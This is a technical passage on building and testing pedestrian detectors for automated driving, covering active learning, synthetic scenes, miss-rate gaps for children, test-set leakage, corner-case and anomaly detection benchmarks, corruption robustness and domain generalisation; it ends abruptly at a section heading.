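Drawing a box took an average of 44 seconds in the 2025 KITTI study, so 100,000 boxes would take over 1,200 hours. Teams use active learning to try to spend that time on the images that will improve the network most. The team labels a first batch of images, trains a detector on them, and runs it on the unlabelled images. Software scores each unlabelled image by how uncertain the detector is about it. Annotators label the highest-scoring images, the team retrains the detector, and the cycle repeats until the detector's score on the development set stops improving.

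One common score is the entropy of the confidence p,

H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0.69 at a confidence of 0.5 and only 0.20 at 0.95. The software can also run the same image through the network several times with random parts switched off and measure how much the answers vary. In query by committee, several separately trained networks process the image, and the score is high if, say, three find a pedestrian and two do not.

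The team measures the saving by comparing active learning with random selection. For illustration, if random selection needs 10,000 labelled images to reach a certain recall and active learning needs 6,000, the saving is 40%. Houben and colleagues report that labelling uncertain images significantly improved networks in image classification. However, they describe most of the studies as academic and doubt that human annotators can work well with the images the method selects. In one segmentation method, for example, people outline objects in sections of 128 × 128 pixels. An annotator who sees only part of a dark coat against a hedge may be unable to tell where the person ends.

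Uncertainty is also a poor guide to objects the network hasn't learned to recognize. If the detector confidently treats a wheelchair user as background, the image gets a low uncertainty score and nobody labels it. Teams therefore need to add random images and search specifically for rare events. They should not use uncertainty to select the main test set, because it would then contain too many difficult images to estimate the miss rate on the road.

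Software can also save time by drafting the labels. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a reduction of up to 33–36% in manual effort with SAM2, a general-purpose model that outlines objects. But annotators who tend to accept suggestions may also accept the model's mistakes.

### Rendered and generated scenes

A simulator such as CARLA can place a child between parked cars at night without endangering anyone, and it provides exact labels. The team can also change one attribute at a time, such as the colour of a coat, to see when the detector fails.

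Generative models learn from existing images to produce new ones. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (Winter, Vivekanandan et al., 2025) compares the main types. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces images while another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This method generates images quickly, but training is unstable and may yield only a few kinds of image. A diffusion model starts with noise and removes it step by step. Its images match the real data more closely but take longer to generate. Newer "world models", such as NVIDIA's Cosmos, also simulate how a scene develops over time.

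All of these models learn to imitate their source data. They can add rain to a familiar street, but if the source data contains hardly any wheelchair users, they have little basis for showing how wheelchair users look and move. Winter and colleagues also warn that conventional generative methods often fail to meet the physical consistency and safety requirements of driving.

There are several ways to measure the gap between synthetic and real images. The Fréchet distance compares the features that a fixed network extracts from each set. With mean μ and covariance Σ for the real (r) and synthetic (s) images, it is

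d² = |μᵣ − μₛ|² + tr(Σᵣ + Σₛ − 2(ΣᵣΣₛ)^½).

A small distance means that network represents the two sets similarly on average. For training data, a more direct test is to train one detector on synthetic images and another on real ones, then compare them on real images.

Synthetic test data need to reproduce the detector's individual errors on real data, as well as its overall error rate. Suppose the team rebuilds 1,000 real scenes in a simulator, and the example detector misses 100 pedestrians in the real scenes and 100 in the simulated ones. The miss rates agree, but if only 30 of the missed pedestrians are the same, the simulation is a poor guide to which real situations are dangerous. The case study by Abbaspour and colleagues adds synthetic scenes with hazardous shadows to the test set and treats the results as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. That conclusion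 is justified only if the detector has been shown to respond to synthetic shadows as it does to real ones.

### People whom detectors miss more often

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on four public datasets. They labelled people's apparent age and gender, and used the existing skin-tone labels in the one dataset that had them. They counted only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or no occlusion.

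| Group | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% |
| Children | 43.89% |
| Men | 20.32% |
| Women | 21.52% |
| Lighter skin | 30.15% |
| Darker skin | 29.71% |

Every detector missed a much larger share of children than of adults. Better detectors did not close this gap in relative terms. Cascade R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 5% of adults but 27% of children. At night, the detectors missed 63% of children on average. The average differences by gender and skin tone were not statistically significant, but at night the detectors missed a significantly larger share of women (36.6%) than of men (33.2%).

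The skin-tone result may not generalise. Three of the eight detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often, by 2 to 4 percentage points. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also found better results for people with darker skin on a selected set of photographs, by every measure except the model's confidence in its correct detections. Other cameras, cities or lighting could produce a different result, so a team has to measure its own system.

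Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they appear smaller in the image. The scarcity of children in the data may also contribute, since only 591 of the 20,115 people with age labels were children. The team can separate the two explanations by comparing children with adults whose bounding boxes are the same height. If detectors still miss children more often, size alone is not the cause.

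People can check a dataset for missing groups without labelling every image. *Data Coverage for Detecting Representation Bias in Image Datasets* (2023) proposes asking them about whole batches. If a batch of 50 images contains no wheelchair users, one answer covers all 50. Otherwise, the software splits the batch and repeats the question. Checking 10,000 images with no wheelchair users would take 200 questions.

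### Keeping the test honest

The example detector's camera takes an image every 0.7 m. If the team randomly assigns 80% of the images to training and 20% to testing, 96% of test images will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. The network can then score well by recognising a particular person in front of a particular shop. To prevent this, the team should assign whole drives to one set or the other, and preferably whole districts.

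Abbaspour and colleagues describe two ways to check for such leakage. Perceptual hashing turns each image into a short code. Similar images get similar codes, so software can quickly find near-duplicates across the sets. Hashing may miss the same street seen from the opposite direction, but comparing GPS positions would reveal it. The paper also summarises a study by Lilja and colleagues, who found that the training and test sets of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 often cover the same places. When Lilja and colleagues put different places in each set, networks that draw road maps from sensor data performed significantly worse, and some earlier conclusions about which designs worked best became doubtful.

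Even a separate test set loses its value if the team keeps using it to make choices. Suppose 20 versions of the example detector all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the team tests each on 1,000 pedestrians. If their errors vary independently, the best version will show a miss rate of about 8% by luck alone. The team should make such choices on the development set and withhold the test set until the final measurement. If the detector fails and the team uses the failures to improve it, the next final measurement needs new test data.

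## Finding corner cases

Scenes that lead to accidents are rare, so a representative test set contains few of them. Engineers therefore also search for failures directly, in recorded drives, in simulation and on the road. They call this searching for corner cases, but the term "corner case" has two common meanings, and each leads to a different kind of search.

### Errors or rare conditions

Houben and colleagues define a corner case as an input that makes the network behave unexpectedly or wrongly. They note that other researchers use the term mainly for rare combinations of input conditions.

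Most recordings have no labels showing what was really in front of the car, so engineers find errors by looking for contradictions. If the example detector first reports a woman at 15 m, software can follow her back through the earlier images and pick out those in which she was visible but missed. Engineers can also compare the detector's output with lidar data or with the output of a larger network that is too slow for the car. Tools such as DeepTest and DeepXplore alter images until a network makes an error. In simulation, the correct labels are known, and people can help search for errors. For *A-Eye* (2022), one person drove a simulated car while seeing only the output of a segmentation network, and a second person, who saw the real scene, stepped in when needed. All of these methods find errors in one version of the network, and retraining may remove some and create others.

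A search for rare conditions can work from scene descriptions without running the network, so its results stay valid when the network changes. But it returns many rare scenes that the network handles well, and it misses ordinary-looking scenes in which the network fails.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) proposes a third definition, based on the training data. An image x with label y is a corner case if its probability P(x, y) under the training distribution is close to zero. The paper distinguishes semantic corner cases, such as an unknown object in a familiar street, from covariate ones, such as a familiar street in fog. By this definition, a scene stops being a corner case once a team adds similar scenes to the training data, even if the detector still fails on it. The definition therefore helps the team decide what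 data to collect, but they still have to test whether the new data helped.

### Five levels

*Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021) sorts corner cases into five levels, ordered by how hard they are to detect in theory.

| Level | What is unusual | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel | Part or all of the image is faulty | A leaf lands on the windscreen, or the setting sun blinds the camera |
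| Domain | The whole setting differs from the training data | A car trained in continental Europe drives off the Channel Tunnel train into left-hand traffic |
| Object | An object of an unknown kind appears | A bear stands in a residential street |
| Scene | Known objects appear in unusual places or numbers | A tree lies across the road, or a demonstration fills it |
| Scenario | Events unfold dangerously or unexpectedly over several images | A person steps out from behind a parked construction trailer |

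Corner cases at the first four levels can appear in a single image, while recognizing one at the scenario level requires a sequence of images. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) adds people pictured on a billboard as a scene-level example, which matters for the example detector because the car should not brake for them.

The levels largely reflect what people find unusual. Breitenstein and colleagues list a rush-hour traffic jam as a scene-level case, but Schmidt and colleagues point out that systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. They also argue that some scenario-level cases call for the car to drive differently, such as by slowing down near parked cars, rather than for better perception.

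### Surprise in video

Bolte, Bär and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving*, look for relevant objects, in relevant places, whose movement the system cannot predict. Their method has four steps:

1. A network predicts the current image from the preceding ones. Software subtracts the real image from the prediction, which leaves an error e(i) at each pixel i.
2. A segmentation network assigns a class to each pixel. The software sets the error to zero outside eight classes of mobile objects, such as people, cars and bicycles.
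3. The software squares the remaining errors and gives more weight to those lower in the image, which are usually closer to the car. With hᵢ as the pixel's row, counted from the bottom, and H as the number of rows, the sum is ε′ = Σ e(i)² · (1 − hᵢ/(H − 1)).
4. It rescales ε′ to a score between 0 and 1.

In a Cityscapes demonstration video, the score peaked when a woman suddenly crossed the street on a bend. Bolte and colleagues could not report a detection rate because they knew of no driving dataset with labelled corner cases.

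The method misses some of the failures that matter most for braking. For example, a man in a dark coat standing still in front of a hedge is easy to predict, so he produces little prediction error. If the segmentation network also labels him "vegetation", the second step deletes whatever error remains. The score is also relative, so when the software rescales it over a single recording, the most surprising image gets a 1 even if nothing unusual happened on the drive.

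### Unfamiliar content in single images

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. After training on ordinary scenes, it should rebuild them well and unfamiliar objects badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests a corner case. The same approach works on sequences. Breitenstein and colleagues judge reconstruction less useful for unknown objects than other methods. A variant generates the image from the segmentation labels. If the network has labelled a dog as "road", the new image shows road where the dog was, and comparing it with the original image reveals the dog.

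A method that needs less computation uses the network's confidence. For each pixel or box, the network computes a raw score for every class, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A low maximum probability suggests an unfamiliar object. However, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which a segmentation network labels a tiger "person" with high confidence.

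Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores. The energy score,

E = −log Σ exp(zₖ),

also takes their size into account. Two classes with scores of 10 and 2 give the same softmax confidence as scores of 3 and −5, about 0.9997, but the energies are about −10 and −3. The higher energy marks the second input as less familiar.

A team can also train the network to be unsure about unfamiliar things. It adds outliers to the training images, for example animals cut from other photographs, and extends the loss to

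L = L_known + λ · L_outlier,

where the second term penalises confident answers on the outliers and λ sets its weight. This costs nothing extra while driving, but the network may learn to recognise only the kinds of outlier it trained on. Breitenstein and colleagues therefore prefer methods that learn from normal data alone.

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) detects anomalies without using example outliers. It takes features from two large pretrained image networks and learns how likely each feature is for each known class. Regions with unlikely features get a high anomaly score. A general segmentation model, SAM3, then averages the scores over whole objects and suppresses them wherever it identifies road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. On one set of small obstacles, this clean-up raised average precision from 60.4% to 81.3%, but it also raised the share of ordinary pixels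 flagged at high recall from 2.5% to 11.0%. That makes it a poor choice for a car that has to find nearly every obstacle.

### Searching recorded drives with words

A vision-language model such as CLIP converts images and text into vectors that point in similar directions when the image and text match. Engineers compute a vector for each recorded image once. They can then search for "a person in a wheelchair crossing at night", and software ranks the images by the cosine of the angle between each image's vector and the query's. People check the top results. Abbaspour and colleagues list automated selection with such models as a stage in modern data pipelines.

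A single vector describes the whole image, so a small person 40 m away may hardly affect it. Searching enlarged sections of the image can help. The larger limitation is that someone has to think of the query, and nobody can write one for an object they have not imagined. This also applies when researchers use these models to outline unknown objects, although *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports better results with text prompts for unfamiliar objects.

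| Method | Input | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error with segmentation | Sequence | Offline, or in the car if both networks are fast enough |
| Reconstruction error | Single image or sequence | Mostly offline |
| Confidence and energy | Single image | Both, since they need little extra computing |
| Training with outliers | Single image | Both |
| Feature likelihood with large models | Single image | Offline |
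| Search with a vision-language model | Single image or short clip | Offline |

SAFe takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, so one hour of the example detector's video, which contains 72,000 images, would take more than six days. Processing only one image per second of driving would reduce this to just under eight hours. Scores that can be computed quickly can also serve as alarms while the car drives, which is a form of runtime monitoring.

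### Benchmarks for unknown objects

Most methods for unknown objects train on Cityscapes, so benchmarks test them with things that Cityscapes does not label as a class.

| Benchmark | Test images | Unknown objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 1,000 | Animals, furniture and other objects pasted into Cityscapes scenes, some with artificial fog |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 275 | Real, mostly small objects on streets and car parks |
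| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 | 26 types, anywhere in the scene |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 | 31 types on the road, including stuffed toys and tree stumps, some at night or in snow |
| CODA | 1,500 | More than 30 categories, marked with boxes |

Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan keep their test labels secret so that developers cannot tune their methods to them. Fishyscapes also introduced a third set of images, with new objects from the web pasted in every three months. CODA, published in 2022, tests object detectors on unusual objects. Detectors trained on large driving datasets reached an average recall of at most 12.8% on these objects.

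The other benchmarks score individual pixels. They report average precision (AP) and FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unknown-object pixels. When Fishyscapes launched, Blum and colleagues concluded that no method was accurate enough for safety-critical use. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) contains the first comparison on its benchmark, and scores have risen a lot since. The 2026 methods *LARAD* and SAFe now each lead one track by AP.

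| Method on SegmentMeIfYouCan | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, at launch | 15.7% | 16.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| Best method at launch | 85.1% | 0.8% | 85.5% | 15.0% |
| UNO (2024) | 93.2% | 0.2% | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| *LARAD* | 90.6% | 0.07% | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| SAFe (2026) | 95.5% | 0.04% | 95.9% | 4.1% |

Scores from different papers are not always comparable. *LARAD* lists an average precision of 93.55% for PixOOD on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, while Delić and colleagues measured 40.6% on the benchmark's validation images.

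Newer datasets show that a high score on one benchmark may be a poor predictor of performance on other streets. ISSU (2025) is a large benchmark with its own training images. UNO, trained on Cityscapes, had an FPR95 of 92.9% on ISSU's static anomaly images, compared with 2.0% on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Training on ISSU's images reduced this to 3.0%, so the unfamiliar setting seems to have caused most of the false alarms. On the temporal subset, however, the rate stayed near 90% even after that training. SAFe performed better under the change of setting, with rates of 16.9% on the static images and 20.4% on the temporal ones.

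Finding anomalous pixels is also easier than finding individual anomalous objects. OoDIS (2025) adds labels for individual objects to the older benchmarks. SAFe's AP on the OoDIS road obstacles is 41.7%, less than half of SAFe's pixel score on the obstacle track. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) introduces four video benchmarks and compares 11 methods on them, because a method that processes each frame separately may find an obstacle in one frame and lose it in the next.

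Lidar has its own benchmark, STU. The part used in *ReinSeg* (2026) has 1,960 scans with about 194 million points, of which only 87,499 belong to unknown objects. On average, that is about 45 of the 99,000 points in a scan. Even an FPR95 of 1% would mean nearly 1,000 false positives per scan.

### From a score to false alarms per kilometre

SAFe's FPR95 of 0.04% on the obstacle track could mean roughly 22 false alarms per kilometre. Ordinary road covers 39% of an average image in that track, so the method wrongly flags 0.0004 × 39%, or about 0.016%, of the image. An average obstacle covers 0.10%. If the false pixels form patches of that size, one patch appears in about every six images. The example detector's camera takes 1,440 images per kilometre, which gives about 225 false patches, or about 22 separate false alarms if each patch lasts for ten images.

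This estimate assumes that SAFe could process every image, but SAFe needs 7.7 seconds per image, during which the car would travel 107 m. It also assumes that ordinary roads produce as many false pixels as the benchmark's roads. If the patches were a tenth of the size, there would be ten times as many. Ignoring small or short-lived patches would remove many false alarms, but also some distant obstacles.

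The obstacle track counts only pixels on the road, so the estimate leaves out false alarms on walls or hedges. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) therefore also tests its method on the full image, using a dataset with labels for everything in view.

A method can detect 95% of the obstacle pixels and still miss many of the obstacles. The same box covers 16 times as many pixels at 10 m as at 40 m. In a test with equal numbers of boxes at each distance, a method could miss most of the distant ones and still detect 95% of the pixels. Chan and colleagues include scores per object for this reason.

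### Systematic weaknesses

Some failures occur on inputs that look ordinary. A systematic weakness is a group of similar inputs, or slice, on which the error rate is well above average. The high miss rate for children is one example, but researchers could measure it only because the data included age labels. Slice-discovery methods look for such groups without labels for the relevant attribute.

Suppose the example detector misses 10% of the pedestrians in a test. Software cuts out each labelled pedestrian with some of the background and uses a pretrained network to turn the cut-out into a vector. It then groups pedestrians with similar vectors and similar detection results, so hits and misses tend to fall into different groups. A person or a vision-language model then looks for what the pedestrians in a group with many misses have in common. For example, they might all be walking past striped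 shop shutters.

Methods for finding groups of inputs on which a network performs poorly find only some of them. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested its method on 1,235 known groups of this kind in photographs, medical images and time series. The method correctly identified 36% of them, which was 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

Software that searches for groups with high miss rates can report weaknesses that do not exist. Suppose it examines 500 groups of 50 pedestrians, and the true miss rate is 10% in all of them. By chance, about 12 groups will show a miss rate of 20% or more. To keep the chance of any false finding below about 5%, the team should treat a group as a weakness only if it has at least 15 misses. This threshold is too low if the software used the misses to form the groups, because it may have put them in the same group.

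New data gives a more reliable answer. The team writes down a description, such as "adults in front of striped shutters", before it looks at any new results. It then collects examples of 200 different new people who fit the description and runs the detector on them once. At the average miss rate, the detector would miss about 20 of them, and it would almost never miss 40 by chance. To check whether the shutters are the cause, the team can render the same people in front of a plain wall.

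### What to do with a found case

The usual response to a corner case is to label it, add similar cases to the training data and retrain. Abbaspour and colleagues call this loop a data flywheel and describe how Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million miles of automated driving. Developers should keep some of the cases they find out of training so that they can test the new network on them. They should also rerun the old tests, since retraining can worsen performance on other cases. *A-Eye* retrained its network with 50 corner cases involving pedestrians and removed an equal number of original images, so that the size of the training set would not affect the comparison.

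Some corner cases need a fix other than more data. If a leaf covers the lens, the pedestrian is not in the image, so the car needs a monitor that detects the blocked view and slows the car. If the detector fails in low sun, the team can exclude low sun from the ODD, as it did fog, until the network improves, but it cannot exclude wheelchair users, because they may appear on any city street.

A search for corner cases may eventually stop finding new ones. To estimate what share it misses, the team can hide known corner cases in the recordings. If the search finds 30 of 50 hidden cases, it probably misses about 40% of similar cases. But the team can hide only the kinds of case it already knows, and a search that relies on the same training data as the detector may miss the same cases the detector does.

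The recordings are also incomplete. The Good–Turing estimate uses the kinds of event seen exactly once to estimate how likely the next event is to be of a new kind. If 10,000 encounters contain 20 kinds of unusual road user that each appear once, the chance that the next encounter brings a kind the team has never seen is about 20 in 10,000, or 1 in 500. The detector may handle many of these new kinds correctly. But they would appear 20 times as often as the 1 in 10,000 encounters in which the car may fail, and searching the existing recordings cannot show how the detector would respond to them.

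## Training for bad weather, sensor noise and unfamiliar places

A team can anticipate many of the conditions that make detection harder, such as rain, blur and sensor noise. It can add them to the training images and measure how much accuracy the detector keeps. But the detector also has to work on streets that look unlike any the team has recorded, and it has no examples of those to learn from.

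The team has few real images even of the conditions it can name. In *Deep Neural Network Perception Models and Robust Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shafiee, Jeddi and colleagues (2020) put thick fog at 0.01% of typical driving in North America. At that rate, the illustrative test drive of 30 million km would include about 3,000 km in thick fog and about three pedestrians to brake for. Researchers therefore test robustness mostly on images they have artificially damaged.

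### Corruption benchmarks

A corruption benchmark is a labelled test set whose images software has damaged in controlled ways, while the labels stay the same. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, built one from Cityscapes and called it Cityscapes-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each type comes at five levels of severity, so a detector faces 75 damaged copies of the test set. The benchmark reports the mean performance under corruption (mPC) and the share of clean performance that this represents (rPC):

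mPC = (1/15) Σ_c (1/5) Σ_s P(c, s)

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

Here P(c, s) is the average precision for corruption c at severity s.

Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 36.4% on clean Cityscapes images and 12.2% on the corrupted ones, so it kept a third of its performance. It kept 60% on PASCAL VOC, a dataset of simpler photographs. Michaelis and colleagues note that Cityscapes contains many small objects. A pedestrian 40 m away is also small in the example detector's input.

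How strongly a corruption changes the pixels is a poor predictor of how much it harms the network's performance. Fog and brightness changes alter the whole image but leave local structure intact, and they did far less damage than impulse noise, which changes only a few pixels. Engineers can therefore easily misjudge by eye which images are hard for the network.

*GIFT* (2026) compares newer training methods on the same corruptions. It counts a detected box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, which is more lenient than the 2019 scoring, so its figures can't be compared with those above.

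| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean | mPC | rPC | Gaussian noise | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42.2% | 15.4% | 36% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| AugMix | 39.5% | 18.1% | 46% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Stylised images | 36.3% | 17.2% | 47% | 4.8% | 3.5% |
| OA-DG | 43.4% | 21.8% | 50% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 44.0% | 29.3% | 67% | 14.5% | 25.2% |

The last row uses DINOv2, a large network pretrained on images from the web. Its weights stay fixed, and only the part that predicts the boxes is trained on Cityscapes. This improved robustness more than any of the special training methods in the table, although even this detector detected few objects under heavy noise. *GIFT* reports a further gain of 7.9% in mPC over the best earlier method.

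*Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested recent detectors, including YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, on corrupted everyday photographs. As the corruption became more severe, all of them lost accuracy in much the same way, so a newer design alone does not make a detector robust to corrupted images.

### Artificial and real weather

Michaelis and colleagues also tested on real images from BDD100K, a large American driving dataset. A detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8% in clear weather and 27.6% in rain. This small difference is weak evidence that the detector can handle rain, because many of the "rainy" images show only wet roads. A detector trained on daytime images scored 30.0% by day and 21.5% at night.

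For fog they used Foggy Cityscapes, in which software adds computed fog to clear images. Contrast falls with distance d by a factor t = e^(−βd), and scattered light replaces what is lost:

foggy pixel = t · clear pixel + (1 − t) · fog colour.

At the densest fog level, β is 0.02 per metre, and a pedestrian 40 m away keeps 45% of their contrast. The detector's average precision fell from 36.4% to 18.7%. Visibility is conventionally the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is 150 m in this fog. An ODD that requires "visibility of at least 150 m" therefore permits this fog, and a detector trained only on clear images could lose about half its average precision within it.

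Scores on artificially corrupted images predict which networks cope better with real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared segmentation networks on synthetic corruptions and on ACDC, a dataset of real streets in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The two sets of scores correlated very strongly, and the worst-case score on synthetic corruptions correlated with the ACDC score more closely than the mean did. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports a strong correlation for artificial snow.

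Both papers conclude that researchers need not collect such images on real roads. This is reasonable for choosing between networks but, as with imperfect labels, a correct ranking does not show that a detector meets an absolute limit. Two networks that score 50% and 60% on artificially damaged images might score 30% and 40% on a real wet night, and the correlation would still be perfect. A safety argument therefore needs real images from every condition in the ODD.

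The standard list of corruptions also only loosely matches the problems a car's camera encounters, and Houben and colleagues warned that it may not be relevant to the application. *DRIVE-C* (2026) comes closer, with 12 types that include glare, a partly covered lens, and over- and underexposure. A baseline network intended to estimate image degradation tracked underexposure well (correlation 0.77) but failed on sensor noise (−0.16), so a car could not rely on it to detect a failing sensor.

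### Augmentation

Augmentation means altering the training images so that the network learns from more varied images than the team recorded. Most of the alterations Houben and colleagues describe fall into four kinds, and each kind can cause different problems.

| Kind | Example | Risk for the example detector |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Flip, crop, rotate or zoom | The boxes have to move too, and an upright box around a rotated person is too large |
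| Colour and filters | Change brightness, contrast, tint or sharpness | Strong darkening can hide a person whose label remains |
| Erasing and mixing | Blank out a rectangle, or blend images | If the rectangle covers a whole person, the detector learns to report people it cannot see |
| Style | Repaint a street in the colours and textures of a painting | Small, distant people may vanish in the new texture |

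Changing the style of training images can help because networks tend to rely on texture more than people do, and noise, snow and blur destroy texture first. When Michaelis and colleagues replaced every training image with a copy in the style of a random painting, performance under corruption rose from 12.2% to 14.7%, but clean performance fell from 36.4% to 28.5%. Training on both the originals and the restyled copies gave 17.2% under corruption and 36.3% on clean images. On the densest artificial fog, training on the combined set raised average precision from 18.7% to 26.2%.

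The same experiment shows why rPC should never be the only target. Training on painted images alone gave the highest rPC, 51.5% against 47.4% for the combined training, but that detector was worse on both clean and corrupted images. Its rPC was higher because rPC measures performance on corrupted images as a share of performance on clean ones, and its clean performance was lower.

Adding an expected disturbance to the training images helps a network handle that disturbance. In earlier experiments cited by Michaelis and colleagues, the benefit hardly carried over to other disturbances, so a network trained on one kind of noise may still fail on another. Training on the benchmark's own disturbances also means it no longer tests how a network handles unforeseen conditions. Michaelis and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on any of the benchmark's 15 types of disturbance, and they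 supply four others for choosing between versions of a network.

### Penalising inconsistent answers

With augmentation alone, the network learns from the clean and the altered image separately. A consistency loss also compares its two answers. For an image x with label y and an altered copy x′, the total loss is

L = L_task(f(x), y) + λ · D(f(x), f(x′)),

where f is the network's output, D measures how far the two outputs differ, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. A common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q). If the example detector gives a pedestrian a confidence of 0.9 in the clean image and 0.6 in an artificially foggy one, D is 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If it gives 0.9 both times, D is zero.

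D is also zero if the detector gives the pedestrian a score of 0.1 both times, so consistent outputs are not evidence that the detector is correct. If λ is too large, training can reward a network for giving the same vague answer to everything.

Houben and colleagues trace consistency losses to stability training, an early method that did not scale to many kinds of alteration at once. Most tests of robust losses at that time used image classification, but researchers have since applied consistency losses to street scenes. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (Schwonberg and Gottschalk, 2025) lists several methods that compare a network's predictions for differently styled versions of the same street. Adversarial training, a related approach, replaces random alterations with ones computed to cause errors.

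### Tuning for the worst condition

Augmentation strength, λ, the learning rate and the number of training steps are hyperparameters, which the team sets before training starts. Software can search for good values. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next setting to try. What the search finds depends on the score that it minimises. If m_c(h) is the miss rate in condition c with settings h, the team can choose between

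average: minimise (1/C) Σ_c m_c(h)

worst case: minimise max_c m_c(h).

In an illustrative case, one setting of the example detector misses 6% of pedestrians by day, 10% in rain and 35% at night, an average of 17%. Another setting misses 12%, 16% and 26%, an average of 18%. The first formula selects the first setting, which misses about a third of pedestrians at night. The second formula selects the second setting, which misses twice as many by day, when most pedestrians are out. A better rule may be to limit the miss rate for each condition and choose the setting with the lowest average among those that meet all the limits.

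The worst case should also cover only conditions in the ODD. If the example car does not drive in snow, including snow in the search could make the network less accurate in rain with no benefit to the car.

### Domains, adaptation and generalisation

Moving a car from Munich to Oslo changes too many things to list them all as corruptions. Machine learning researchers call this a change of domain. One common definition of a domain is a joint distribution P(x, y) of images x and labels y. The images may change, for example because streets are darker. The mix of labels may change, for example because more people walk near a stadium. The same image may also get a different label if one dataset counts a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and another as a rider.

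Domain adaptation requires images from the new domain, usually without labels. *ICM* (2026), for instance, trains on 2,975 labelled clear-weather images from Cityscapes and 1,600 unlabelled images from ACDC. Shafiee and colleagues describe a gradual version by Dai and Van Gool, who adapted a daytime network first to twilight images and then to night images.

Domain generalisation assumes that the team has no images from the new domain. This is harder than domain adaptation, but it matches the situation of a car entering a street nobody recorded. In practice a manufacturer would use both, adapting the network to the cities where it plans to launch and relying on generalisation for conditions it did not anticipate.

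### Four ways to generalise

The first family of methods randomises style during training, so that the network cannot rely on it. Many of these methods use adaptive instance normalisation. At some layer, the network represents an image by channels of numbers, and the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel capture much of the image's style. Software replaces them with those of another image s:

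x′ = σ(s) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(s).

A daytime image can take on the style of a dark photograph if each feature channel is rescaled to the photograph's mean and standard deviation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 by day, and 1 and 0.5 in the dark photograph. A value of 7 then becomes 1.5, which is still one standard deviation above the mean, so the shapes stay the same while the look changes. The new style can come from paintings, photographs or text-to-image models. One method, CLOUDS, uses a language model to write descriptions of traffic scenes and an image generator to draw them.

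Whitening instead removes style. Instance normalisation sets each channel's mean to 0 and its standard deviation to 1. Whitening also removes the correlations between channels, because these carry style too, by pushing the channels' covariance matrix towards the identity matrix. Some correlations help to recognise objects, so instance selective whitening compares the covariance of an image with that of an altered copy and suppresses only the entries that change.

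Feature alignment trains the network so that its features have the same distribution in every training domain. Estimating such distributions directly is infeasible with thousands of dimensions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids this by comparing pairs of examples. For features s from one domain and t from another,

MMD² = mean k(s, s′) + mean k(t, t′) − 2 · mean k(s, t),

where the kernel k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|² / 2σ²) is 1 for identical features and close to 0 for distant ones. The first two terms measure similarity within each domain and the third measures it across domains. Take a single feature with the values 0 and 1 by day and 2 and 3 at night. With σ = 1, MMD² is about 1.16, and it drops to 0 if training moves the night values to 0 and 1. The team adds MMD² to the training loss. In domain adaptation one of the two sets comes from the target, and in generalisation both come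 from different training domains.

Feature alignment can do harm if the domains differ in content. If daytime images contain four times as many pedestrians as night images, forcing the features to match can push the features of night-time bins and posts towards the region that the network uses for people, or push the features of people towards the region for bins and posts.

Meta-learning rehearses the shift. In each round, the team splits its training domains into a set A, perhaps day and rain, and a set B, perhaps dusk. The network takes a trial step on A, θ′ = θ − α∇L_A(θ), where θ stands for its weights. The software then measures the loss on B with the trial weights and changes the real weights to reduce

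L_A(θ) + γ · L_B(θ′).

Training favours weight updates on familiar data that also improve results on held-back data, and the split between the two changes each round. The held-back data can only be as varied as the domains the team has collected, so training on day, rain and dusk scenes from one German city may help little in Oslo.

### Ordinary training as a rival

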